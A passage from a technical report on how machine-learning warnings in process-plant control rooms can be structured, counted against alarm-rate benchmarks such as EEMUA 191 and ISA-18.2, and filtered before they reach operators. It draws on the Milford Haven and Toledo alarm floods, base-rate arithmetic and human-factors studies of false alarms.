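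The 2026 revision did not fill these gaps. According to iTeh Standards' *April 2026 Update* (2026), an article by a company that sells standards, the changes include comments on shelving, more settings for filtering out noise and optional severities for individual limits. None of these concerns machine learning. In the same month, the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert more than 430 of its industry specifications into formats that AI tools can use more easily. That should help models interpret plant data, but it doesn't specify what a model's own output should contain.

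Plants do not need to wait for another revision, because OPC UA lets vendors and industry groups define new types of condition with extra fields. The nine-field record could be one of these types, which seems more practical than inventing a separate format. However, if each vendor adds its own version of "confidence", the plant will again have to translate between them.

### Data categories and maintenance records

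The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a professional network of engineers, researchers and regulators. Its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) is intended to help engineers find how data could contribute to harm, from a system's design to its disposal. The 2025 edition lists 25 categories of safety-related data, such as requirements, staffing, maintenance and accident investigation, and adds another for information about how far a system can be trusted.

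The category for machine learning covers only training data. A model's forecast would probably be "dynamic" data, which the system processes while it runs, but so would the temperature reading behind the forecast. The forecast might also be "predictive" data. The categories are useful for checking that a safety review is complete, but a filter could not use them to separate a measurement from a forecast.

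The 2026 guidance also lists 24 properties that data may need, and these are more relevant to the record. They include traceability to a source, intended destination, lifetime (when the data expires) and a "Goldilocks" property, which means there is neither too much data nor too little. Engineers consider what would happen if the data lost each property, then design the system to preserve the ones that matter. But these properties are design requirements, and the operator needs a value. For example, an engineer might require temperature readings to be no more than ten seconds old, but an operator could not use that requirement to decide when to cut the feed to a reactor.

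The nuclear maintenance requirements are closer to plant practice. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish synchronous data, which the plant collects in time with a clock or a process, from asynchronous data, such as readings from manual rounds. Static data, such as safety limits, stay the same until an authorised person changes them. These definitions would help an engineer record the state of the input data, but they don't cover a model's outputs.

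They also describe a chain in which data become information, then an insight, a decision and an action. The kind-of-claim field roughly records how far along this chain an output is, from a measurement at the start to a recommendation near the end. In their application, though, the action is to perform or defer maintenance, which usually allows much more time than a control-room upset does. The basic contents of a work order at Salem include its type, equipment location, description, priority and approximate dates. These are enough to plan a repair, but the list has no entry for the probability that the repair is needed or the model that suggested it.

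### A reactor forecast written out as a record

The following example is illustrative. A reactor normally runs at 150°C, and its contents release heat as they react. An ordinary alarm sounds at 165°C, and at 180°C the safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down, which ruins the batch. The operator can prevent this by cutting the feed, but the temperature takes six minutes to respond. At 14:00 a model issues this record:

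| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Predicted |
| Equipment concerned | Reactor R-201 |
| Possible consequence | Serious: emergency shutdown and loss of the batch |
| Time available | Respond by 14:14 |
| Confidence | 80% that the temperature reaches 180°C between 14:20 and 14:30 |
| State of the input data | Uncertain: the coolant flow meter reports an internal fault |
| Model and version | R-201 temperature forecast, version 3.2 |
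| Intended recipient | Operator |
| Automatic action | None |

The deadline is 14:14, six minutes before the earliest predicted time of 14:20. If the ordinary alarm would sound at about 14:12, the operator would have only two minutes but needs five to assess the situation and cut the feed. The forecast is therefore a good candidate for an alarm, provided that tests have shown that enough of the model's earlier forecasts were right. Under the sample priority scheme given earlier, a serious consequence with 14 minutes available gets medium priority. At 14:05 only nine minutes remain, and the priority rises to high under the same scheme without any new output from the model.

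Suppose the documented response requires a field worker to read the gauge on the coolant pipe before the operator cuts the feed, if an input is doubtful and there is time. The field worker calls back at 14:04 to report normal flow. The meter has failed, and the model has treated its false low reading as a loss of cooling. The operator leaves the feed on, watches the temperature and requests a repair. If the gauge had shown no flow, the operator would still have had ten minutes to complete the response, which takes five.

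Now suppose the record lacks the state of the input data. This could easily happen under OPC UA, because the OPC Foundation requires a server with no quality information to report the quality as "Good". The alarm shows the operator a serious consequence, a probability of 80% and apparently sound data. The operator checks the coolant flow on the screen and sees that it is close to zero. This seems to confirm the alarm, but the reading comes from the same broken meter. The operator follows the procedure, cuts the feed and ruins the batch in a healthy reactor.

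Omitting the deadline could be worse. If the cooling really had failed, and the filter held the forecast until the hourly review at 15:00 because it had no deadline, the reactor would shut down before anyone read the forecast. Only the safety system would then be preventing a more serious accident.

SCSC calls the general fault "defaulting", in which a system fills a gap with a standard value that someone later mistakes for a real one. It suggests a validity flag, a separate marker for whether the value is genuine. In the nine-field record, "unknown" serves the same purpose, but only if the plant has written rules for handling it. A reasonable rule for the reactor would be to treat unknown inputs like uncertain ones and send the field worker to the gauge.

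### Objections to a fixed scheme

Categories overlap, which is one objection to using a taxonomy. James Inge developed a taxonomy of data categories and then examined the faults that data can have. SCSC reports that he concluded a rigid taxonomy was unhelpful because the properties of data vary independently of one another. This is a strong argument against assigning every output to one of 25 categories, but a much weaker one against a record with separate fields, since those let a forecast be severe, uncertain and urgent in any combination.

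The categories in the kind-of-claim field can still overlap. For example, a message that a reactor will overheat and that the operator should cut the feed is both a prediction and a recommendation. The plant could split it into two linked records, so that the operator can accept the prediction and reject the advice. An estimate and a prediction can also be hard to tell apart when a model projects a slightly old reading forward. A workable rule is to call the output a prediction if it concerns a time after the model issued it. Engineers can test such rules by having two colleagues separately label the same fifty outputs. If the labels often differ, the definitions need more work before they are used in a filter.

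The objection about careless entries is harder to answer, because plants already have this problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that the detail in work orders varied across the site, and they used language-processing software to sort the orders into categories. An engineer in a hurry will probably pick the first value in the menu or copy the previous record. The best protection is to leave people as little as possible to enter. In the nine-field scheme, people judge the type of claim, the consequence and the recipient once for each type of output, during a review, and software fills in most of the other fields each time an output is produced.

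Software can also check for impossible combinations, such as a prediction without a model version or a deadline that has already passed. But it shouldn't simply discard the records that fail. SCSC describes a hazard study in 2020 in which the team considered how a system would detect and reject bad data, but overlooked what would happen if the rejection continued for a long time. In a control room, if all of a model's records failed the check, the operator would see nothing from the model and might assume that the plant was fine. The software should therefore issue a separate notification when rejections repeat. Engineers will also enter "unknown" everywhere if doing so has no consequences, but if it blocks every message, they will make up values to get their messages through.

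Finally, the severity label may come from a model. A vendor might use a language model to rate the possible consequence of each output, especially for events that no rationalisation team has considered. The label would then be another machine-learning output, with its own errors and version. If the same model produced both the forecast and the rating, a single flaw in how it represents the plant could make both wrong, and a filter that relied on the rating might hide the forecast from anyone who could notice the mistake.

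In OPC UA, an algorithm can change the limits of adaptive alarms. For alarms on deviation from a set point, an optional field keeps the original set point so that engineers can undo the algorithm's changes. A plant could treat severity the same way, by recording the team's rating next to the model's and marking which is which. It could also let the model raise a rating but require a person's approval to lower it. This would prevent the model from downgrading a dangerous event on its own, but a model that rated everything as severe would still give the operator too many warnings. If the team has never rated an event, the model's rating may be the only one available, and the filter should treat it as provisional until someone has reviewed it.

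## How many warnings, and how many false ones, an operator can handle

The best-known limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body, first published in 1999. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that a fourth edition came out in December 2024 and that ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are aligned with the guide. Those alarm-rate limits cover how many alarms an operator receives, but not how many of them may be false. A plant that adds machine learning needs to know both, because a model that looks for rare events can be wrong nearly every time it warns and still have high overall accuracy.

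### The alarm-rate benchmarks

EEMUA 191 has one scale for alarm rates during steady running and another for the minutes after a major upset. The table follows *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005), which added the "possibly" ratings to fill gaps in the guide. All rates are alarms per ten minutes for one operator.

| Average in steady running | Rating | Rate after a major upset | Rating |
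|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Over 100 | Excessive; the operator will probably stop using the system |
| Over 10 | Very likely unacceptable | | |

IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 use nearly the same numbers, with a target of about one alarm per ten minutes in steady running and an alarm flood defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 also recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days.

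These figures began as judgements about good practice. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) traces much of EEMUA 191 to a survey of control rooms that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in the late 1990s. Reising and Montgomery put the survey average at about five alarms per ten minutes, five times the guide's target. The human-factors engineer David Strobhar told Automation World (*Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, 2010) that the EEMUA targets were mostly consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. The first edition of EEMUA 191 included a warning that its target for how useful operators find their alarms came from industrial experience rather than theory. Atkinson found that the third edition had dropped this warning.

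Support for the flood limit came later. In a 2004 study for the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, Reising and two colleagues filmed operators handling upsets in a training simulator and estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds to deal with. Earlier research on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten in ten minutes. The same reasoning doesn't produce the limit for steady running, since one alarm every ten minutes would take up only 8% of an operator's time. That limit depends on a judgement about how much time to leave for the rest of the job.

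Plants can meet the steady-running target, but they rarely meet the one for upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, and about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes. The industry as a whole probably does worse, because companies had data more readily available for their better consoles. Even in this sample, 24 of the 37 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Companies in the study also complained that the targets were "devoid of context", since the same targets apply to a small, simple unit and a large, complicated one.

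Two experiments at Louisiana State University tested alarm rates directly. In the first, more than 30 students worked on a pipeline simulator in ten-minute runs. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, which Strobhar and the university's Craig Harvey wrote for *Chemical Processing*, reports no difference in response time at one, two, five and ten alarms per run. At twenty, responses slowed significantly, and Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, called the loss of performance severe. These results fit EEMUA 191 fairly well. Strobhar saw a contradiction because the guide rates ten alarms in ten minutes as very likely unacceptable, but that rating is for an average in steady running. A ten-minute test is closer to the guide's upset scale, on which ten alarms is about the limit of what is manageable.

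The second experiment used 25 working refinery and pipeline operators in one-hour runs, at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, found a significant difference in response time between the rates of 25 and 30 alarms. According to Chemical Processing, the operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue. If the operators were working for all of that time, 30 alarms would take about 780 seconds of work in every 600. The operators spent less time on the low-priority alarms, which made up 80% of the total, to protect their response to the high- and medium-priority ones. A plant that gives its model's warnings low priority should expect operators to neglect them in the same way during an upset.

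Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the EEMUA and ISA targets are conservative. That seems right for alarms that an operator can deal with in 20 seconds, in an experiment with no other duties. However, a machine-learning warning may take much longer. An anomaly score with no stated cause might take five minutes of searching through trends and calling a field worker. Two of those in ten minutes would occupy the operator completely, so counting each as one alarm understates the load. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) states that cutting the number of ordinary alarms is useful, but that each one still has to help the operator recognise the problem and act on it.

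### The floods at Milford Haven and Toledo

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid hydrocarbons built up in the plant for hours until they escaped and exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive's investigation report, records 275 alarms for two operators in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, far above the rate at which EEMUA 191, a later guideline, expects an operator to give up on the alarm system. According to the report, the screens also gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

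After the accident, HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest. It also advised that a plant's ultimate safety shouldn't depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the survey behind EEMUA 191 found that the same problems were widespread in industry.

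They were still present 28 years later. On September 20, 2022, an upset at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, sent liquid naphtha, a light petroleum product, into a drum meant for fuel gas. Field workers tried to drain the drum, and the naphtha they released caught fire, killing two of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms at one console in the 12 hours before the fire. In the last two of those hours, there were between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes.

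The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was colour-coded as high priority, but no operator radioed the field workers until 6:17, just after a second alarm for an even higher level. The console received 55 alarms in that time. Across the last 75 minutes, six alarms out of 203 produced 47% of soundings, and the most frequent went off 22 times in one minute. That alarm was for high flow from another unit into the drum, a clue to where the liquid was coming from. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire.

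Both plants really were in trouble during their alarm floods, so false alarms were not the main problem in either. A machine-learning model trained on normal operation will also tend to give its highest scores during an upset, when the operator has the least time to read them. A plant that tests a model only on quiet days will therefore underestimate its effect. The model's errors make this worse. CISA and its partner agencies warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further human error.

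Monthly averages can hide an alarm flood. The ISA-18.2 target allows a console to be in flood for 1% of a month, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes is about 7.2 hours, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood in a single shift and still meet the target. The Toledo console was within the targets for most months of 2022. The investigators recommended that ISA add targets for the number of floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate. According to a later status report from the Board, the refinery has since begun tracking every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

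### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Four quantities determine how often a model's warnings are right:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events for which the model warns.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of event-free scores that still produce a warning.
- **Base rate** is how often the event occurs, here as a share of all scores.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of warnings that are true.

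The last of these follows from the other three. Call the sensitivity S, the false-positive rate F and the base rate B, and suppose the model produces N scores. Real events account for B × N of them, and the model warns about S × B × N. The remaining (1 − B) × N scores are event-free, and F × (1 − B) × N of those produce false warnings. Dividing the true warnings by all warnings, N cancels out:

Positive predictive value = (S × B) / (S × B + F × (1 − B))

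When B is very small, the false warnings dominate the bottom of the fraction even if F is small too.

If a model at a plant scores 2,000 signals once a minute, it produces 2.88 million scores a day (2,000 × 1,440). With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it issues about 2,880 false warnings a day, or 20 every ten minutes. If two real events occur each day, each showing up in one score, and the model catches 95% of them, it gives an average of 1.9 true warnings a day, so about one warning in 1,500 is true. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the model classifies 99.9% of scores correctly.

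Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every event would only raise the number of true warnings from 1.9 to 2 a day. The false-positive rate has to fall instead. The table shows by how much, with sensitivity held at 95%.

| False-positive rate | False warnings a day | False warnings per ten minutes | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,880 | 20 | 0.07% |
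| 0.005% | 144 | 1 | 1.3% |
| 0.0005% | 14.4 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.00005% | 1.44 | 0.01 | 57% |

To meet the benchmark of one alarm in ten minutes, the model needs a false-positive rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Even at that rate, its warnings would use up the operator's whole allowance, leaving no room for the plant's ordinary alarms, and 76 warnings in 77 would be false. For most warnings to be true, the rate must be below about one in 1.5 million. Raising the cut-off to reach these rates would also lower sensitivity, so the real figures would be worse than those in the table.

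### Correlated scores

The average of 2,880 false warnings a day is the same whether or not the scores are independent, but correlation changes when the warnings arrive. If false warnings were independent and averaged one every ten minutes, a ten-minute period with more than ten would occur about once in 1,900 years. Floods happen because a signal that looks odd at 10:00 usually still looks odd at 10:01, and because one disturbance can affect many signals.

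When false scores persist over time, software can interrupt the operator less often by sending one notification per episode. If each false excursion lasted 30 minutes, the 2,880 false scores a day would form only 96 episodes, and the operator would get a false notification about once every 15 minutes. That is within the benchmark, without any improvement to the model. If each real event also produced one notification, roughly one notification in 50 would be true.

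Correlation between signals has the opposite effect. If a typical disturbance affects 48 signals at once, the 96 episodes arrive in two bursts of 48. The daily average is unchanged, but the operator now has two floods a day.

Correlation also makes some common safeguards weaker than they look. Suppose engineers require two high scores in a row before the model warns. With independent scores, this would cut the false-positive rate from one in a thousand to one in a million. With 30-minute excursions it removes only one false score in thirty. Test results have a similar weakness. A month of testing yields 86 million scores, but if they contain only 60 separate disturbances, the plant has about 60 pieces of evidence on how the model behaves in one. (Ways of grouping and filtering warnings are the subject of the next section.)

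### Calibration

A yes-or-no warning looks the same whether the model gave the event a probability close to 100% or one just above the cut-off. Displaying the probability shows the difference, provided the model is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability p happen in a proportion p of cases. Engineers check this by grouping past forecasts by their stated probability and counting how many of the events happened. If a model has given a 70% probability 200 times, about 140 of those events should have happened. If the forecasts were independent, any count from 127 to 153 would be within normal chance variation.

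Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that always gave the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would never distinguish a failing pump from a healthy one.

A change in base rate can destroy calibration. Because faults are rare, developers often train a model on a sample with equal numbers of faulty and normal periods. The prior odds of a fault in that sample are 1 to 1, so an output of 90% means that the readings are nine times as likely with a fault as without one. If a fault is actually present in one period in a thousand, the odds are 9 × 1/999, and the operator sees "90%" when the true probability is 0.9%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real base rate, but for a failure that the plant has had once in ten years, they can only estimate that rate roughly.

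Someone also has to decide which warnings were true. Atkinson had qualified operators go through the same simulated upsets and sort the alarms into five categories, from needing action to being a nuisance. Thirteen took part in one scenario and six in the other. Their agreement was 0.18 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want 0.8 when consequences are serious. Atkinson measured whether alarms were useful, not whether they were true, but operators would probably disagree about many machine-learning warnings too. Setting a criterion in advance, such as whether the reactor reached 180°C, avoids most of this disagreement.

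If a model forecasts overheating and the operator prevents it by cutting the feed, the temperature never reaches 180°C and the log records the warning as false. So a model that operators trust will look less accurate than it is. The best remedy is to run the model for a time without showing its forecasts to anyone, although the plant's staff can't reasonably do this forever if they believe the model could prevent an accident.

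### Setting the threshold

A model's cut-off sets the balance between misses and false alarms. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006), Wickens, Dixon and Johnson treat this balance as separate from how reliable the system is. The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

Let M be the loss that a warning would prevent if the event is real, and A the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the event has probability p, warning the operator saves p × M on average and wastes (1 − p) × A. The warning is worth giving when the saving is larger, which is when

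p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs $500 in checking and distraction, and a miss costs $500,000. The threshold for showing a warning is then 500 / 500,500, or about 0.1%. In the example with 2,000 signals and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the average warning has only a 0.07% chance of being true. The false warnings cost $1.44 million a day and the true ones save $950,000, so the plant would be better off without the model. At a false-positive rate of 0.005%, the false warnings cost $72,000 a day, and the model is well worth using if its sensitivity doesn't fall much.

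The formula needs only the ratio of the two costs, so a team has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. If the answer is nine, the threshold is 10%. The team doesn't have to put a price on a death, which many people would refuse to do. The ratio will differ between hazards, so a single cut-off for a whole plant is hard to justify.

The main weakness of this method is that it treats each warning separately. A threshold of 0.1%, set by cost alone, allows up to 999 false alarms for each real event, and no operator could respond to them all. The thousandth false alarm of a shift also costs more than the first, because it may keep the operator from something important or lead them to ignore the next alarm. The saving M also shrinks, because a warning saves nothing if the operator ignores it.

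It therefore makes sense to use the cost formula first and then test the result against what the operator can handle. Engineers can run the model on past data, including past upsets, add its warnings to the alarms that operators already received, and count the total in each ten-minute period. If the total is too high, they can raise the cut-off and work out how many more real events the model would miss. Even at 95% sensitivity, the model in the example misses one event every ten days. If the plant can't accept the misses at a workable cut-off, it needs a better model or automatic protection, because the operator can't compensate for the model's shortcomings.

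### How people respond to false alarms and misses

People who receive many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, note that people have regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. Laboratory participants often match their response rate to the share of alarms they believe are true, so they respond about 70% of the time to an alarm that is right 70% of the time. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that just under 10% of participants instead took an all-or-nothing approach, mostly ignoring alarms that were right 25% of the time and following those that were right 75% of the time.

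*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014), by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, reports the experiments closest to a control room. Participants supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The researchers kept the alarm system's ability to detect faults constant and varied the base rate of faults, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants couldn't check alarms, most either consistently responded to them or consistently ignored them, and consistent ignoring appeared only when half or fewer of the alarms were true. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took extra effort. They ignored more again when the second task was more demanding. Checking therefore protects against the cry-wolf effect only while operators have time to check, which they don't have during a plant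 upset.

False alarms make people less willing to act on a warning, which researchers call lower compliance. Misses make people less willing to assume that silence means all is well (lower reliance), so they watch the raw data more and have less time for other work. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this distinction in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), with 32 students who did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both and did more harm to overall performance. This suggests that a plant can't safely assume false alarms are harmless, though students in a laboratory don't face the consequences of missing a reactor fault.

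*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, is the best-known attempt to find the minimum reliability at which an aid is useful. They combined 35 results from 20 studies, comparing how reliable an aid was with how well people performed using it. Below a reliability of roughly 70%, people did worse with the aid than with none. Performance was more closely related to reliability when workload was high, apparently because busy people depended on the aid to keep up their performance on other tasks.

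A model that is more than 70% reliable may still not be good enough for a control room. Reliability in these studies usually means the share of all judgements that are correct, and events in the laboratory are common. The model with 2,000 signals is 99.9% reliable by that measure, but only one in 1,500 of its warnings is true. The same problem arises with d′, a measure of how well a detector separates events from non-events that doesn't depend on the base rate. A reliability of 75% with balanced errors corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. The example model has a d′ of about 4.7, which would be excellent in an experiment, yet its operators would still be right to ignore almost all of its warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar difficulty when it looked for an acceptable accuracy for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, because the software's accuracy could come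 out very high or very low depending on the method of analysis.

The crossover also depends on how well people do unaided. A student searching for targets on one screen may be right most of the time without help, so a mediocre aid helps little. But nobody can watch 2,000 signals at once, so a model that is right less than 70% of the time might still be better than no model, if it warns rarely enough.

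Later research casts doubt on the idea that people use an aid sensibly once it passes some level of accuracy. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found the opposite problem. Its participants had an aid that reported its degree of certainty and had a d′ of 3, which means about 93% accuracy if misses and false alarms are equally likely. They underused it so badly that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements far more efficiently than participants combined theirs with the aid's.

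Experienced professionals may cope with false alarms better than students. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues analysed almost 500 real alerts from five US control centres. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. However, controllers can judge an alert almost immediately because they can see on the radar whether two aircraft are converging. A plant operator has much less to check a forecast against, which makes the cry-wolf effect more likely in a plant than these results suggest.

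## How outputs should be filtered before they reach the operator

A plant whose model warns too often can raise the model's cut-off, but the model will then miss more real events. The plant can instead leave the cut-off alone and filter the warnings before they reach the operator. A filter can use information that the model may lack, such as which units are out of service and which other warnings are already on the screen. But any filtering step can also remove a true warning without the operator knowing.

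### One upset, step by step

In this example, one of two cooling-water pumps trips at 10:00. A reactor receives less water and starts to warm up. The condenser of a distillation column also receives less, so the column's pressure starts to rise. Over the next ten minutes, the plant's models produce 60 outputs. The ordinary fixed-limit alarms bypass the filter and go straight to the operator.

| Step | Effect on the outputs | Left |
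|---|---|---|
| Reject outputs with invalid inputs | 6 depend on a failed level transmitter, and one notice about the transmitter replaces them | 55 |
| Remove repeats | 22 repeat a warning that is already active | 33 |
| Merge outputs about the same event | 14 about the reactor become one, and 10 about the column become another | 11 |
| Suppress what the plant's state makes irrelevant | 4 concern a dryer that is out of service for cleaning | 7 |
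| Rank by consequence and time available | The order changes | 7 |
| Route to other people | The transmitter notice goes to a technician, and 2 forecasts of bearing wear go to the maintenance planner | 4 |
| Hold back low-ranked items while the rate is high | A forecast of slightly off-grade product waits | 3 |

When a cooling pump trips, the filter shows the operator three separate warnings: the reactor is likely to overheat, the column pressure is likely to reach its limit, and the remaining cooling pump is overloaded and may trip too. All three have the same cause, but the filter doesn't combine them because each needs a different response.

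**Invalid inputs.** A reading can look invalid because the process really is far from normal. Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response*, analysed the alarm records of an ammonia plant where a single code covers both a failed instrument and a measurement outside the instrument's range. A filter that rejected every output with that code would discard warnings when a temperature had risen above the instrument's range. Checking a second instrument before rejecting the output is safer. Several instruments failing in one area within a minute should also trigger a separate warning, because a fire can cause this.

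**Repeated warnings.** A deadband stops a warning from switching on and off near its cut-off. The warning might start when an anomaly score reaches 0.90 and clear only when it falls below 0.80. A delay holds the warning back until the score has stayed high for some time, perhaps a minute. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) says engineers can tune delays, deadbands and smoothing together by plotting the real events caught against the false alarms.

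If the operator has four minutes to respond, a filter that delays the warning by two minutes uses up half of that time. A deadband can also hide a second fault on the same signal. If the reactor's score has been at 0.93 since 10:01 and a new fault pushes it to 0.97 at 10:06, the warning is already active, so the operator sees nothing new. The filter should therefore notify the operator again when the score or the possible consequence rises by a set amount.

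Removing repeated alarms doesn't prevent alarm floods. In *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, Manca and Fay used alarms from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers often test their methods. The alarm system had smoothing and deadbands, and no alarm switched rapidly on and off, but the plant's 300 upsets still set off 7,343 alarms, or about 24 each.

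**Merging.** Many of the alarms in an upset result from one failure. Herdt and colleagues cite research on a three-day alarm flood in which alarms on two main variables would have been enough. The simplest rule merges outputs that concern the same equipment and occur within a few minutes of each other. *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* presents a way to find the alarm that came first.

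A filter that merges alarms into one event can hide a second fault that happens at the same time. *Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of the Tennessee Eastman simulation in which the ratio of two feeds went wrong and a cooling-water valve began to stick, both at the eighth hour. The reactor temperature set off its low alarm and later its high alarm, and the disturbance spread to the pressure, the level and other feeds. If a filter had merged all this into one event called "feed imbalance", the operator could have corrected the feed while the valve went on sticking.

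The same thing could happen in the cooling-pump upset. Suppose that one of the 14 outputs about the reactor is a high anomaly score on the feed pressure, caused by a leaking seal on the feed pump. The leak is unrelated to the cooling water, but the filter merges the score with the other 13 outputs because they all concern the same reactor at the same time.

Merging can also hide escalation. In *OperAItor*'s simulated plant, a single condition can first cause an alarm, then activate an interlock and finally stop the plant. A merged message has to change at each stage, or the operator will still see only the original alarm.

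**Plant state.** A low-flow warning on a dryer is irrelevant while the dryer is out of service, but the control system may show the wrong state. At Milford Haven it showed a valve as open when it was shut, and a filter relying on that signal would have suppressed the wrong warnings. The dryer might also still contain hot material that can catch fire. The suppression rule should therefore use measurements, such as zero motor current and a temperature below 40°C, instead of a manually entered status. It should cover only named warnings and end automatically when the dryer restarts.

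Herdt and colleagues tested a filter that muted alarms the operator seemed to expect, since an expected alarm adds little. They tried to detect expectation with an eye tracker. Twenty-four engineering students predicted alarms on a simulated plant while keeping the level in a tank between 20% and 60%. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice shortly before its alarm, and the reading was close to its limit, fluctuating or heading past it, the software dropped the chime and showed only an outline. The students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their control of the tank. Someone can look at a reading several times because they don't understand it, so muting an alarm seems much safer than removing it.

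**Ranking.** Every output stays in the list, but operators in an alarm flood work from the top, so a low rank can have the same effect as suppression. The time available is a less reliable input than the severity of the consequence because it is usually an estimate. *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm* deals with variables for which an alarm at the limit comes too late to prevent an accident, and estimates the time left from how fast they are changing. Suppose the reactor is at 156°C, shuts down at 180°C and is warming by 1.5°C a minute. It will shut down in 16 minutes, so if cutting the feed takes six minutes to work, the operator has ten minutes to act. If the true rate is 3°C a minute, the operator has only two. An output with a severe consequence and an unknown deadline should therefore go near the top.

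**Routing.** A routed warning is useful only if someone is there to read it. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a plant that sends critical alarms to a coordinator's phone at any hour, but non-critical ones only during business hours. A non-critical alarm at six on a Friday evening would wait until Monday morning. That delay is reasonable if the condition can't become critical over the weekend, so the filter should check routed warnings again as their deadlines approach.

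Routing also removes information that the operator might have used. In *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for the control room of a particle accelerator, operators pass alarms to technicians because the frequency, timing or context of an alarm can point to failing equipment. If software sends every bearing forecast directly to the planner, an operator can't connect a forecast with an odd noise that a field worker mentioned. Putting the forecasts in a list that operators can open, but that never interrupts them, would mostly solve this.

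**Holding back.** The last step applies only when warnings arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Its weakness is that minor warnings are most likely to be clues during such a flood. At Toledo, the most frequent alarm had little value as an interruption but pointed to where the liquid was coming from. Each held item needs a release deadline. If the operator has to act on the off-grade product by 11:00, the filter should show the forecast by 10:50 even if the flood continues.

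### Models that filter alarms

An engineer can write most of these rules by hand. Researchers also train models on past alarms to do some of the merging and ranking. They have concentrated on recognising alarm floods that resemble earlier ones, finding the first cause, and predicting which alarms will recur.

Manca and Fay's method recognises alarm floods by turning the on-off history of each alarm into numerical features and matching them to classes of past floods. It then estimates the probability that the flood is of a new kind. The test data contained 310 alarm sequences in 14 classes. In tests with complete sequences, the method identified a median of 100% of known floods, compared with medians of 77% to 92% for four existing methods. The reference classes came from an earlier clustering program by the same research group. Both the program and the new method use convolutional kernels,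 so the comparison may favour the new method somewhat.

Operators need the answer early, but in the first ten minutes the best methods identified only about 63% to 66% of known alarm floods. The new method took up to an hour to reach its best performance, and it mistook some new kinds of flood for known ones. With the best setting, which the researchers found from the test results, its success rates on known and new floods averaged 94.7%. The remaining errors could be serious, because a filter that mistakes a new flood for a known one may show the operator the wrong cause and hide the alarms that don't fit it.

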